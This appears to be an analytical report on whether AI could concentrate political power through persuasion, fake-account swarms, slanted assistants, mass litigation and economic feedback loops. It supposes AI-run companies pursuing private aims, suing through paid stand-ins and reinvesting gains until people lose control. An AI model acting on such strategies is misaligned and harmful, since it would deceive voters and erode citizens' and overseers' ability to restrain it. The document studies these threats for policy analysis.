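Brendan Nyhan and colleagues argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) that fears about AI persuasion will probably prove exaggerated. They argue that most people see little political news and will continue to see little, and that lasting change in public opinion has always been hard to achieve. They expect AI to reinforce existing habits more than it changes them. Such fears are widespread. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites an eight-country survey in which 84% of people said they were concerned about AI-made fake content.

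The effects are probably smaller outside a survey. Participants sign up to answer questions and earn money for paying attention. Chen and colleagues found from their transcripts that people from Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people from Meta. In a real campaign, the other side also gets to reply, and if both sides have equally good chatbots, much of the effect may cancel out. Some participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want.

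The objection that participants were only being polite has become weaker, because the 2026 follow-up still found a shift five to ten months later, which politeness is unlikely to explain. The point about attention seems much stronger, and Hackenburg and his colleagues concede it in all three papers.

There is a little evidence from settings other than surveys. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give a point to anyone who changes it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some of them under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments earned points several times as often as human ones. Reddit and the forum's moderators protested, and the researchers did not publish the study. The readers were not paid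 to take part, and none seem to have noticed that the accounts were AI. But people who post there are asking for someone to change their mind, unlike most voters.

Campaigns may also soon not need to seek out conversations with the public. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange text messages with the public. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week without being paid to, sometimes about politics.

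The effects measured in the experiments are probably close to the most that one conversation can achieve. How much of that effect an actor can use depends on how many people it can reach. The best opportunities would be in contests that nobody else is paying attention to, such as a ballot measure or a local primary, where there may be no rival chatbot.

### Fake crowds

Coordinated fake accounts can influence people who only read, whereas a chatbot needs people to reply. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) describes how AI could improve on older bot networks. It defines a swarm as a group of AI-controlled personas that keep a stable identity and a memory, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, and adjust to how people respond, all with little human supervision. Older bots needed a person to write their script,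 and the repetition often gave them away.

The main danger Schroeder and colleagues describe is false consensus. People take cues from what others appear to believe, so a hundred AI-run accounts that seem to belong to independent neighbours may influence someone whom a single argument would not. Swarms of these accounts could also harass critics or discourage particular groups from voting. Schroeder and colleagues propose continuous monitoring for statistically unlikely coordination, simulations to test platforms' defences, and action against the market for fake engagement. They argue that such swarms are becoming possible, but they do not measure any swarm's effect on opinion.

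Fake accounts are cheap to open. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked the prices of the text-message verifications that sellers use to open them and found that one with an American number cost about 26 cents on average. At that price, $1 million would pay to verify nearly four million accounts, though platforms would close many of them.

The influence operations that investigators have documented have struggled to reach people. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert operations that used its models and had links to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. It rated them on a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 means that an operation has provoked a policy response or violence. None scored above 2, as they had posted in several places without building a real audience. OpenAI had an interest in finding little harm because it was assessing the misuse of its own product,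 but it also had data that nobody else did.

The best-measured influence operation came before modern AI. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter during the 2016 election. Eady and colleagues (2023) combined survey answers from about 1,500 American users with the posts in their feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of them were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting. Later operations may have been more effective and gone undetected.

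The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, says AI suits influence campaigns because it can write many versions of one story, spread them through automated accounts and track which versions do well. This might let a campaign reach a large audience by trial and error. If one post in 10,000 becomes popular by luck, an operation that writes 100 posts will usually have no popular posts, while one that writes a million can expect about 100. However, platforms limit how many people see posts from new accounts, and rivals can flood the same feeds.

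### Assistants that lean one way

The maker of a popular AI assistant doesn't have to find an audience, because its users start the conversations. In a background report for a project that Luxembourg, Ukraine and Spain co-chair, the Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) describes language models as new gatekeepers of information. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to AI, suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

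Some experiments show that a biased AI assistant can influence people who aren't looking for political advice. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. These people were more likely to argue for that answer, and a survey afterwards showed that their own opinions had shifted towards it, though most had not noticed the bias.

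In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues gave each of 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. Participants discussed obscure policy questions with it, then played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. People from both parties moved towards the chatbot's slant, even when it opposed their own politics. Those who knew more about AI seemed to move less, which is encouraging, but the evidence is weak in a study of this size.

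AI models can shift political opinion without anyone intending it. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter et al., 2024), 935 registered American voters discussed Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three commercial models. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone, but the models tended to favour Biden, and his lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to AI influencing opinion without direction. It doesn't show that the models had any goal, because a lean can come from the training data.

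Suppose 20 million voters ask an AI assistant about politics during a campaign, and its political slant permanently changes the votes of only one in 200 of them. That would be 100,000 votes, 200 times as many as contacting a million strangers would change, and the assistant's maker would pay nothing to reach those voters.

Detection is the main obstacle. Crude bias is easy to spot. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions the model receives before each conversation. A company that left out some facts, or biased its assistant's answers only for voters in a few districts, would be much harder to catch. Outsiders can ask an assistant the same questions every day and compare the answers,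 but they can't easily see the answers each user gets.

Nyhan and colleagues, who are generally sceptical about mass persuasion, expect some of the greatest effects where a state controls AI development, because a government could build its preferred account of events into the technology. An automated actor could do the same only if it owned a popular assistant, had influence over a company that did, or could change the material that assistants learn from. A pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda has tried the last of these, publishing millions of articles that were apparently meant for machines, since few people visited the sites. In 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news sources, found that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. A later academic study of the same network found a rate of only 5%. The results probably differ because the testers asked different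 questions, since a chatbot is more likely to repeat a planted story when no reliable source has covered the subject.

### Rules on bots and synthetic political content

Since 2019, California has made it illegal to use a bot to mislead someone in the state about the bot's artificial identity in order to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The ban applies to companies too, so it would cover an AI-run company, but it would be harder to enforce against a software agent with no company behind it.

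Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has generally required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Publishers must also label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act lets a company or other legal person take that responsibility, so an AI-run company might try to claim the exemption. The Act also classifies AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but the resulting duties don't apply yet.

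American rules are patchier. After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that restrictions on robocalls cover AI-generated voices, and fined the consultant responsible $6 million for disguising where the calls came from. The Federal Election Commission decided in 2024 not to write new rules on AI, saying that its ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates already applied. More than half the states have laws on election deepfakes, but courts may not uphold them all. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's, one for conflicting with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, and the other for violating free speech.

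Most of these rules depend on disclosure, but disclosure doesn't seem to make AI much less persuasive. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive when it said it was an AI, Lin and colleagues' chatbots persuaded people who knew they were talking to an AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. Labels would still make a fake crowd less convincing, because accounts labelled as AI are no evidence of what a neighbourhood thinks.

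Rules on paid advertising may do more. Since October 2025, political advertisements in the European Union have had to name who paid for them, and foreign sponsors may not buy any in the three months before a vote. Google and Meta responded by no longer selling political advertising there. This removed the cheapest way for an unknown actor to find people to talk to, but it also removed the only quick way for small parties and new candidates to reach voters. It does not affect AI assistants that voters already use.

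## Lawsuits as a means of influence

Voters and officials can ignore messages, but a defendant who ignores a lawsuit usually loses it. In US federal court, a defendant normally has 21 days to answer the complaint, the document that starts a case. If the defendant doesn't answer, the judge can rule for the plaintiff without a trial. A plaintiff doesn't need public or political support to sue, so the courts are an obvious route to influence for an AI system that has money but no connections.

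### What a lawsuit can change

Winning a case can change the law for everyone, because lower courts have to follow a higher court's ruling, or precedent, in later cases. American companies are free to spend on elections because of a precedent. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, wanted to offer cable viewers a film attacking Hillary Clinton in 2008. It lost in the trial court and appealed, and in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down bans on such spending, one of which Congress had passed eight years earlier.

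A constitutional ruling is also the hardest kind of policy gain to reverse, because only the Court or a constitutional amendment can undo it.

A lawsuit can also succeed by causing delay. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency adopted the Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon dioxide from power stations. States and coal companies sued, and in February 2016 the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the plan while the case continued. The plan never took effect, and the next administration repealed it. The Court ruled for the challengers in 2022, six years after it had suspended the plan.

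The suits against Colorado's AI law may also have worked without a ruling, since the state weakened the law while they were pending. But some Colorado politicians already wanted to soften it, so the suits may only have sped up the change.

The third use of a lawsuit is to wear down an opponent, which doesn't require winning. A small newspaper may withdraw a story, or a town council may withdraw a rule, because it can't afford to defend it in court. AI could make the most difference to this use, because it lowers the cost of suing much more than it helps a weak argument convince a judge.

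### Choosing which cases to fight

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the American law professor Marc Galanter tried to explain why courts tend to favour the powerful even when judges are fair. He distinguished "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", such as insurance companies, which go often. Repeat players know the procedure and the court staff, and they often wrote the contract in dispute. They can also accept losing some cases, because they care about their overall results across hundreds of lawsuits.

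Galanter's most important point for policy is that repeat players can choose which cases produce precedents. Suppose 100 workers bring similar claims under an unclear clause in a new law, and ten of them have very sympathetic stories. The employer can settle with those ten for $50,000 each and then fight one of the weakest claims. If it wins on appeal, judges will apply the ruling to the remaining claims and to future ones. None of the ten workers had a reason to refuse $50,000 in order to improve the law for strangers.

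Settlements seem to have skewed precedent in favor of employers under the Family and Medical Leave Act, which gives many American workers unpaid leave. Catherine Albiston (1999) studied the published court opinions on the act and found that employers won most of them. Workers with strong claims had often settled, and a settlement creates no precedent. She called this the paradox of losing by winning.

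Win rates support Galanter's argument less clearly. Stanton Wheeler and colleagues (1987) studied nearly 6,000 state supreme court cases from 1870 to 1970 and found that stronger parties had a consistent advantage, but only of about five percentage points. Reginald Sheehan and colleagues (1992) found little sign that richer parties did better in the US Supreme Court, where the justices' ideology mattered more.

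Neither result is decisive, because litigants settle most disputes. If both sides can see who would win, they have little reason to pay for a trial, so the cases that reach judgment tend to be close. A repeat player could gain a great deal by settling its worst cases and still win only slightly more than half of the rest. I therefore put more weight on Albiston's study, though it covers only one statute.

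All of these studies concern human litigants. AI could reduce the gap by telling a one-shotter how the procedure works and what similar claims have settled for, but it can't give her 99 other cases to trade off against her own. An automated actor that controlled many companies could bring the same claim in 20 courts, drop the cases where the judge seemed sceptical, and appeal the most promising one.

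### The price of a weak lawsuit

A nuisance suit pays only if the defendant believes the threat to sue. Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of winning $100,000, so it is worth $5,000 on average. If suing costs $20,000, the plaintiff would lose $15,000 on average by going ahead. A defendant who knows this can ignore the threat.

Now suppose AI cuts the cost of suing to $500. The plaintiff would gain $4,500 on average by going to court, so the threat to sue is credible. If the defence still costs $20,000, the defendant expects to lose $25,000 in court, including $5,000 in damages, and would be better off settling for anything less. The plaintiff would accept anything over $4,500. If they split the difference, the defendant pays $14,750 for a claim worth $5,000.

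A defendant who expects many such claims might do better to fight them all, because plaintiffs would learn that they can't profit by suing. Large companies sometimes have this policy. A family business that expects to be sued only once gains nothing from a reputation for fighting claims, so it is an easier target.

A plaintiff with a political aim can benefit from a lawsuit even if it loses. If a chemical company would pay $50,000 to stop a local group from publishing its findings, and a $20,000 lawsuit would probably silence the group, then suing is worthwhile even if the company is certain to lose in court. AI makes such suits cheaper, but a rich plaintiff could already afford them.

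### What human litigants have done

Patent-assertion companies, which critics call patent trolls, are the closest human precedent for mass nuisance litigation. They buy patents and demand payment from businesses that may be infringing them. The White House reported in 2013 that these companies brought 62% of American patent suits in 2012, up from 29% in 2010. Part of the increase came from a 2011 law that stopped plaintiffs from suing many unrelated defendants in one case.

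James Bessen and Michael Meurer estimated that patent claims by companies that own patents but don't make products from them cost their targets $29 billion in 2011. Other scholars objected that much of this was licence fees and settlements, which move money from one company to another and may sometimes pay for a real invention. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Scott Kominers found that these companies sued firms with a lot of cash, and that it made almost no difference whether the cash came from the business that allegedly infringed the patent. This suggests that they chose defendants much more for their ability to pay than for the likelihood that they had infringed.

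One of these companies, MPHJ Technology, sent letters to more than 16,000 small businesses. In the letters, it claimed that the businesses infringed its patents by scanning documents to email, and it asked for around $1,000 per employee. The Federal Trade Commission said MPHJ had threatened lawsuits it was not prepared to file. Under a 2014 settlement, MPHJ agreed to stop making deceptive claims. With current AI, a company like this could draft all 16,000 complaints, which would make its threats harder to dismiss.

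Patent litigation has also shown how an unseen organiser can sue through human stand-ins. In 2022 Colm Connolly, then the chief federal judge in Delaware, began asking who owned the small companies filing patent suits in his court. Some owners, including a man who ran a food truck, had agreed to own a patent company in return for a small share of the proceeds, while a consulting firm found the patents and made the decisions. Connolly referred the lawyers involved to disciplinary authorities. The organisers were human, but an AI system could make the same offer, and few judges ask who is behind such companies.

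In 2007 the news site Gawker reported that the investor Peter Thiel was gay. Thiel later secretly spent about $10 million on other people's lawsuits against Gawker. One was by the wrestler Hulk Hogan, over a sex tape that Gawker had published. In March 2016 a Florida jury awarded Hogan $140 million. Gawker filed for bankruptcy that June and closed its main site in August. Hogan later settled for $31 million.

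Hogan's lawyers reportedly dropped a claim that might have made Gawker's insurer pay. That choice would make more sense for a funder who wanted Gawker to go bankrupt than for a plaintiff who only wanted money. But Hogan had a strong case, and it is hard to know what Thiel could have achieved with a weak one. The public learned about his role only after the verdict. Most American courts still don't require litigants to name who is funding their case, although Connolly and the federal court in New Jersey do.

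Commercial funders pay for other people's lawsuits in return for a share of any winnings. Westfleet Advisors, a consultancy, estimated that American funders had about $16 billion under management in 2024. An AI-run fund could enter this market without a legal claim of its own.

Companies have also sued their critics directly. A SLAPP, short for strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit that aims to silence criticism. The Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe counted more than 1,000 between 2010 and 2023, though it is a campaign group and decides for itself which suits to count. In March 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered the environmental group Greenpeace to pay more than $660 million to Energy Transfer, a pipeline company, over protests in 2016 and 2017. The judge later cut this to about $345 million. Greenpeace calls the case a SLAPP, while Energy Transfer says it was about unlawful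 acts, not speech. The jury agreed with the company.

### What AI has changed in court so far

Many more people are now suing without lawyers, and some use AI to do it. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about twenty years, roughly 11% of cases had at least one side without a lawyer, but in the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8%. There were 41,490 such cases that year, up from an average of 23,210 a year up to 2022, and nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs.

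Shah and Levy can't prove that AI caused this, because everybody got access to it at the same time, but their evidence is fairly persuasive. The rise was concentrated in case types where writing a clear account of events is most of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and almost absent from patent and securities cases. They also ran 200 complaints from each year through an AI-text detector, which flagged one of the 800 filed from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. That sample included complaints written by lawyers. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* notes that Shah and Levy's paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

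More polished complaints don't seem to win more often. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared self-represented litigants' complaints that showed signs of AI drafting with others from the same period. The AI-flagged complaints cited more legal authorities but did not have a higher win rate, and judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. Habitual litigants did not account for most of the increase in filings, since the flagged complaints were more likely to come from people who had not appeared in the sample before.

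Cohen-Sasson estimates that only about 14% of the free-form complaints filed since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI drafting. If those complaints are 7.5 percentage points more likely to be dismissed, the average dismissal rate rises by only about one point. This is compatible with Shah and Levy's finding that there was little change in how cases without lawyers end. The dismissal rate in their data went from about 60% to 63%.

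The settlement figures are more relevant to nuisance suits. Among cases without lawyers that ended within 180 days, the share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%, and the number of settlements more than doubled, from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900. Outright wins stayed below 1%. This pattern could mean that defendants were paying to end weak cases, or that AI helped people explain good claims clearly enough for defendants to take them seriously. Nobody has published the settlement amounts, which might help show which explanation is right.

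The cases have also become more work. By the second quarter of 2025, cases without lawyers generated 158% more docket entries (the filings, orders and hearings that a court records) in their first 180 days than before AI. This is partly because there were more cases, but each case also had 38% more entries. Cases with lawyers on both sides had 23% more, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

Employers are paying for some of this. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, counted 49% more employment suits by people without lawyers in 2025. Shah and Levy worry more about federal agencies, which cannot easily hire more lawyers when suits against them increase. They expect the problem in civil rights, immigration and benefits cases. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers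 fell in immigration and Social Security cases, so this worry currently has better support in civil rights cases.

Other countries have seen similar increases. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 surges in demand for public services that officials or other credible sources blamed on AI, 19 of which involved courts or legal services. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. The list can't show how much of any surge AI caused, because it includes only surges that someone had already blamed on AI.

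They also found that people still did almost everything except the writing. Software that files claims by itself was "not yet evident". Most users seemed to be acting in good faith, and only a few cases involved organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to voter registrations in the United States.

**Invented cases.** Language models sometimes make up court decisions, which people then cite in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of rulings in which a judge found or suspected that a party had relied on AI-invented material. By the end of 2025 it had passed 500 entries, involving both lawyers and people representing themselves, but it doesn't cover inventions that nobody noticed.

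The penalties have mostly been small, and the embarrassment is probably worse for a lawyer than the fine. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. In 2025 a retired judge overseeing part of a case in California ordered two large firms to pay about $31,000.

### Complaints to the consumer bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency, runs a complaint system that works a little like a free court. Anybody can complain about a bank or a credit bureau, and the company is supposed to respond within 15 days. The agency received about 1.3 million complaints in 2022. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,657,600 for 2023, 3,187,900 for 2024 and 6,635,400 for 2025, roughly five times the 2022 total.

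About 88% of the 2025 complaints concerned credit reports. CFPB officials blame several overlapping causes: credit repair firms that use the system for their clients, social media influencers who tell their followers to complain, AI tools that may act for people, and new businesses that dispute accurate information to raise credit scores. The officials don't estimate how much AI contributed. Complaints had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

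Companies reported suspected fraud to the CFPB in about 469,800 complaints. More than 90% of those reports came from a single credit bureau, which either had an unusual problem or was unusually quick to suspect fraud. American Banker's *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal citing abuse* reports that the agency took a different view under President Biden, when it said lenders and credit bureaus had offered no credible evidence that credit repair firms were behind the rise in complaints.

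Complaints about credit bureaus often succeed. The three national bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with some relief other than money, such as correcting or deleting an entry, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Some of those corrections were surely deserved. But if checking a disputed debt costs a bureau more than deleting it, some people will also have got rid of accurate records, much as defendants settle weak lawsuits because fighting them would cost more.

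The agency responded by making it harder to complain. It now verifies the email address and phone number of people who open accounts, and warns them that they must first dispute an error with the credit bureau. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group for low-income consumers, objects that the warnings appear before every kind of complaint, including those about mortgages, and that they followed requests from the industry (NCLC 2026). Whoever caused the flood, the companies that people complain about got a rule they wanted. An actor that disliked a regulator could try to cause such a flood, hoping that the regulator would shut people out or lose credibility, though nobody has shown that this happened here.

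### Could an AI-run company sue like this?

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which an AI-run entity sued in its own name. The best-known suits about AI as a legal subject come from Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist who wanted the law to recognise his AI systems as inventors and authors. He brought the American cases in his own name and lost. The Delaware draft would make the position of AI-run companies clearer by letting them sue and be sued "at the agent's direction" (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*). Arbel and colleagues want the same for their A-corps.

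Unlike the individuals behind the wave of new suits, an AI-run company would have to hire a lawyer to sue in federal court. Many states let an employee speak for a company in small claims courts, but those courts handle little that affects policy. A lawyer who signs a weak complaint risks a fine and the loss of her licence, so every federal case that an AI-run company brings would involve a human who could be penalized for it.

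The company could get around this by paying individuals to sue, as Thiel did. The federal filing fee is $405, so the $10 million he spent would cover the fees for almost 25,000 suits, or about 60% of the non-prisoner federal cases in which somebody lacked a lawyer in 2025. AI could write the complaints. But the company would need thousands of people with plausible grievances, and many states have laws against stirring up litigation or practising law without a licence. Someone would probably notice the scheme or reveal it. The plaintiffs would also mostly lose. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a study which found that plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017.

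**Standing.** A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, which means showing that the defendant caused it a concrete injury that the court can remedy. In 2024 the Supreme Court wrote that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" when it rejected a challenge to the abortion drug mifepristone by doctors and medical groups who neither took nor prescribed it. Standing also limits mass claims. In 2021 the Court ruled that only 1,853 of the 8,185 people whom the credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged as possible terrorists or criminals could recover damages for it, because TransUnion had not sent the other people's reports to anyone.

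A plaintiff in federal court must show an injury, which is easier for a company that a rule regulates because the cost of complying usually counts as one. A company can also choose to enter a regulated business. In *Corner Post* (2024), the Supreme Court let a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees, because the six-year time limit starts when the rule first harms the plaintiff. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in her dissent that new companies could now attack old rules indefinitely. An AI system that can register a company in an afternoon could use this ruling to challenge old rules, though the company would have to do some real business.

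Winning such a case may also achieve less than it used to. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges generally can't issue injunctions that protect people who are not parties to the case. It left open whether a judge can still strike down an unlawful agency rule for everyone, which is what opponents of a regulation usually want.

The example of a 5% chance at $100,000 gives a rough idea of which fee and cost rules would stop a nuisance suit. Every line of the table after the first assumes that AI has cut the plaintiff's own costs to $500.

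| Situation | Plaintiff's average result from suing | Most the defendant would pay to settle |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, and each side pays $20,000 | Loses $15,000 | Nothing, since the threat is empty |
| Plaintiff uses AI | Gains $4,500 | $25,000 |
| Plaintiff also pays the $405 fee and $3,000 for a lawyer | Gains $1,095 | $25,000 |
| AI cuts the defence to $500 as well | Gains $4,500 | $5,500 |
| Loser pays both sides' costs, and the defence costs $20,000 | Loses $14,475 | Nothing, since the threat is empty |

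The filing fee would have to be about $4,500 to deter this plaintiff, and a fee that high would keep out most people with genuine claims without deterring a rich actor. Schmitz and colleagues similarly note that fees are among the quickest ways to stop a flood of requests to public services, but also fall hardest on the poor. They describe a more targeted remedy from the Netherlands, where firms had been filing objections to property tax valuations on behalf of owners. A reform stopped the firms from collecting fees on certain requests.

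Making the loser pay the winner's legal costs works much better in the example, and courts in England and many other countries usually do this. American courts normally leave each side to pay its own lawyers. But the rule works only if the loser can pay. An AI-run company with $1,000 in its account could lose only $1,000, and its owner could register another company the next day. A court can sometimes prevent this by ordering the plaintiff to deposit money in advance. The rule also discourages honest plaintiffs with uncertain cases, and it would discourage them more than an actor with millions to spend.

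Nearly 40 US states have anti-SLAPP laws, which let a defendant ask a judge early in the case to dismiss a suit over protected speech. Many of these laws also make the plaintiff pay the defendant's legal costs if the judge agrees. North Dakota, where Energy Transfer sued Greenpeace, has no such law, and federal courts disagree about whether to apply state anti-SLAPP laws. A plaintiff who can choose where to sue will look for a court where these protections don't apply. The European Union adopted its own anti-SLAPP rules in 2024, mainly for cross-border disputes.

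Judges can punish frivolous filings and bar a persistent litigant from suing again without permission. But such an order applies to a named litigant, so it is less effective against someone who can sue through fifty companies. A public register of owners, like the one proposed for A-corps, would make these orders much more effective.

Congress sets the number of federal judges, which Shah and Levy note has grown little since 1990. So far the courts have coped, and cases without lawyers take about as long as they did before the pandemic. If the backlog grows, it will help some litigants more than others. For example, a company can keep selling a harmful product while the people suing it wait for a decision.

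AI could help judges with the extra reading, but its errors have already ended up in court rulings. In October 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, admitted that their staff had used AI to prepare rulings that contained serious errors. Both judges withdrew the rulings. Shah and Levy suggest sending more of the simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist the main judges, or perhaps creating a new lower court that decides such cases mostly with AI.

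Defendants can adopt AI without waiting for a reform. If it cuts their legal costs as much as the plaintiff's, the most they would pay to settle the example claim drops from $25,000 to $5,500, close to what the claim is worth. Large companies are probably closer to saving this much than small ones, since they already have lawyers who can check what the AI writes. A village newspaper facing its first lawsuit would have to trust the AI's draft or pay someone to check it.

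## Whether economic and political power could reinforce each other until people lose control

An AI system that wins a tax break or a favourable court ruling can spend some of the money it gains on winning the next one. If each success paid for a bigger one, even a modest actor could eventually become too powerful for voters or governments to restrain. Human companies have had the same opportunity for more than a century, though, and democratic governments still tax and regulate them. The best-known reason to expect a different outcome with AI comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that governments look after people partly because they need them, and that AI could end that need.

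### Why governments need their citizens

Citizens influence their government deliberately when they vote, protest or sue. They also influence it without trying, because it needs them to pay taxes, work, serve as soldiers and obey most laws voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues suspect this unintended influence may matter more than elections. People rarely notice it, because nobody has seen a state that could do without it.

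For over a century, workers have received about 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. Consumer spending, most of it paid for with wages, makes up about 70% of GDP. A government that wants revenue therefore has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed. Kulveit and colleagues think states built public schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even the autocratic governments of South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies after about two generations.

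Governments also need people to use force. Police officers and soldiers come from the public, so a ruler who mistreats the public risks a coup, or an uprising that the army refuses to stop. Ordinary officials can also check a ruler to some extent by applying harsh rules leniently.

AI could weaken people's control over government. If machines do most of the work, most tax revenue will come from whoever owns the machines. Autonomous weapons would not refuse an order out of sympathy, and automated surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it grew. AI systems might also write and interpret so much of the law that people could no longer use it without AI help.

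Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood to show what happens to tax revenue:

highest possible revenue from taxing work ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε × (1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, such as machines and software, and 1 − α is the share that goes to workers. ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes on it rise. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60% of income, a government could raise at most about 46% of GDP by taxing work. With the same ε, that limit would fall to about 18% if workers received 20% of income, and to just under 5% if they received 5%. Governments collect much less than the limit, but once the limit falls below their spending, they need money from elsewhere, and AI profits are the obvious source.

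People could lose control without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to a faster rival, and an army that does the same may lose a war. When companies that gain from automation lobby successfully for more of it, the state needs workers even less, so people have less bargaining power the next time those companies lobby.

Kulveit and colleagues also warn that the most popular solution could make matters worse. If the government taxed AI profits and paid everybody an income, people would have money again, but they would rely for their livelihoods on a government that no longer needed them. This would require people to trust the state completely when it had the least reason to be trustworthy.

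Nobody has yet measured this process, so the argument is based on history and economic reasoning. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some ways to detect it, including measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's role in lobbying.

### The loop in numbers

A simple model shows how demanding the money part of the argument is. Suppose that every dollar an actor spends on influence brings back $2.50 in policy gains. That is roughly the return Kang estimated for American energy lobbies, which people ran, if it includes the original dollar. Suppose too that the actor spends a share *b* of those gains on influence again. Each dollar then leads to 2.5 × *b* dollars of spending in the next round, and spending grows only if

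2.5 × *b* > 1

so *b* must exceed 40%.

A round of spending lasts as long as a policy takes to pass and pay off, which is often several years. An actor that starts with $1 million and reinvests half of its gains will be spending about $9.3 million a round after ten rounds. If it reinvests 30%, its spending will have fallen to about $56,000 a round by then, and its total spending will never exceed $4 million.

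Companies run by people seem to put far less than 40% of their political gains back into politics. The 93 firms that lobbied for the 2004 tax break saved more than $62 billion. Forty percent of that would be about $25 billion, or about eight times what all American candidates, parties and other organisations raised for the 2000 elections. Owners usually want to keep the money or spend it on the business.

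An AI-run company with no owners could set *b* as high as it liked. An A-corp has less freedom because humans must own it. Arbel and colleagues expect that an owner who disliked the AI manager's private aims might take out all the company's money and close it. But if the company were doing well, the owner might let the AI spend some of the money on those aims, as a kind of salary. She might therefore tolerate some political spending she had not chosen.

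The model also assumes that whoever pays for the influence gets the whole benefit. The return in Kang's study went to whole coalitions, because a rule that helps one energy company usually helps its competitors too. If a company spent alone and received a tenth of its coalition's gains, it would get back 25 cents for each dollar, and its spending would shrink even if it reinvested everything. One dominant company, or a very well organised industry, could therefore sustain the loop much more easily than hundreds of small AI-run companies.

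The return of $2.50 per dollar would also fall as spending grew. In Kang's estimates, spending ten times as much only about doubles the effect. Raising spending from $1 million to $10 million would therefore raise an actor's gains from $2.5 million to about $5 million, or 50 cents per dollar, which is too little to sustain that spending at any value of *b*. If returns fall smoothly at this rate, an actor that reinvests half of its gains will stop growing at about 1.4 times its original spending, and one that reinvests everything will stop at about 3.7 times.

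Returns on lobbying can fall because lobbyists pursue the most valuable and winnable policies first, officials have limited time, and rivals spend more when they see that they are losing. Kang studied one industry over two years, so these multiples are not reliable forecasts. They do show that the first dollar can earn a high return even if the feedback between money and political power soon stops.

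Cheaper influence would raise this ceiling without removing it. Suppose AI made all lobbying ten times cheaper and rivals did not respond. The same budget would have about twice the effect, so each dollar would return $5, and an actor's spending would grow if it reinvested more than 20% of its returns. If it reinvested half, its spending would still stop growing at about 3.7 times the original level.

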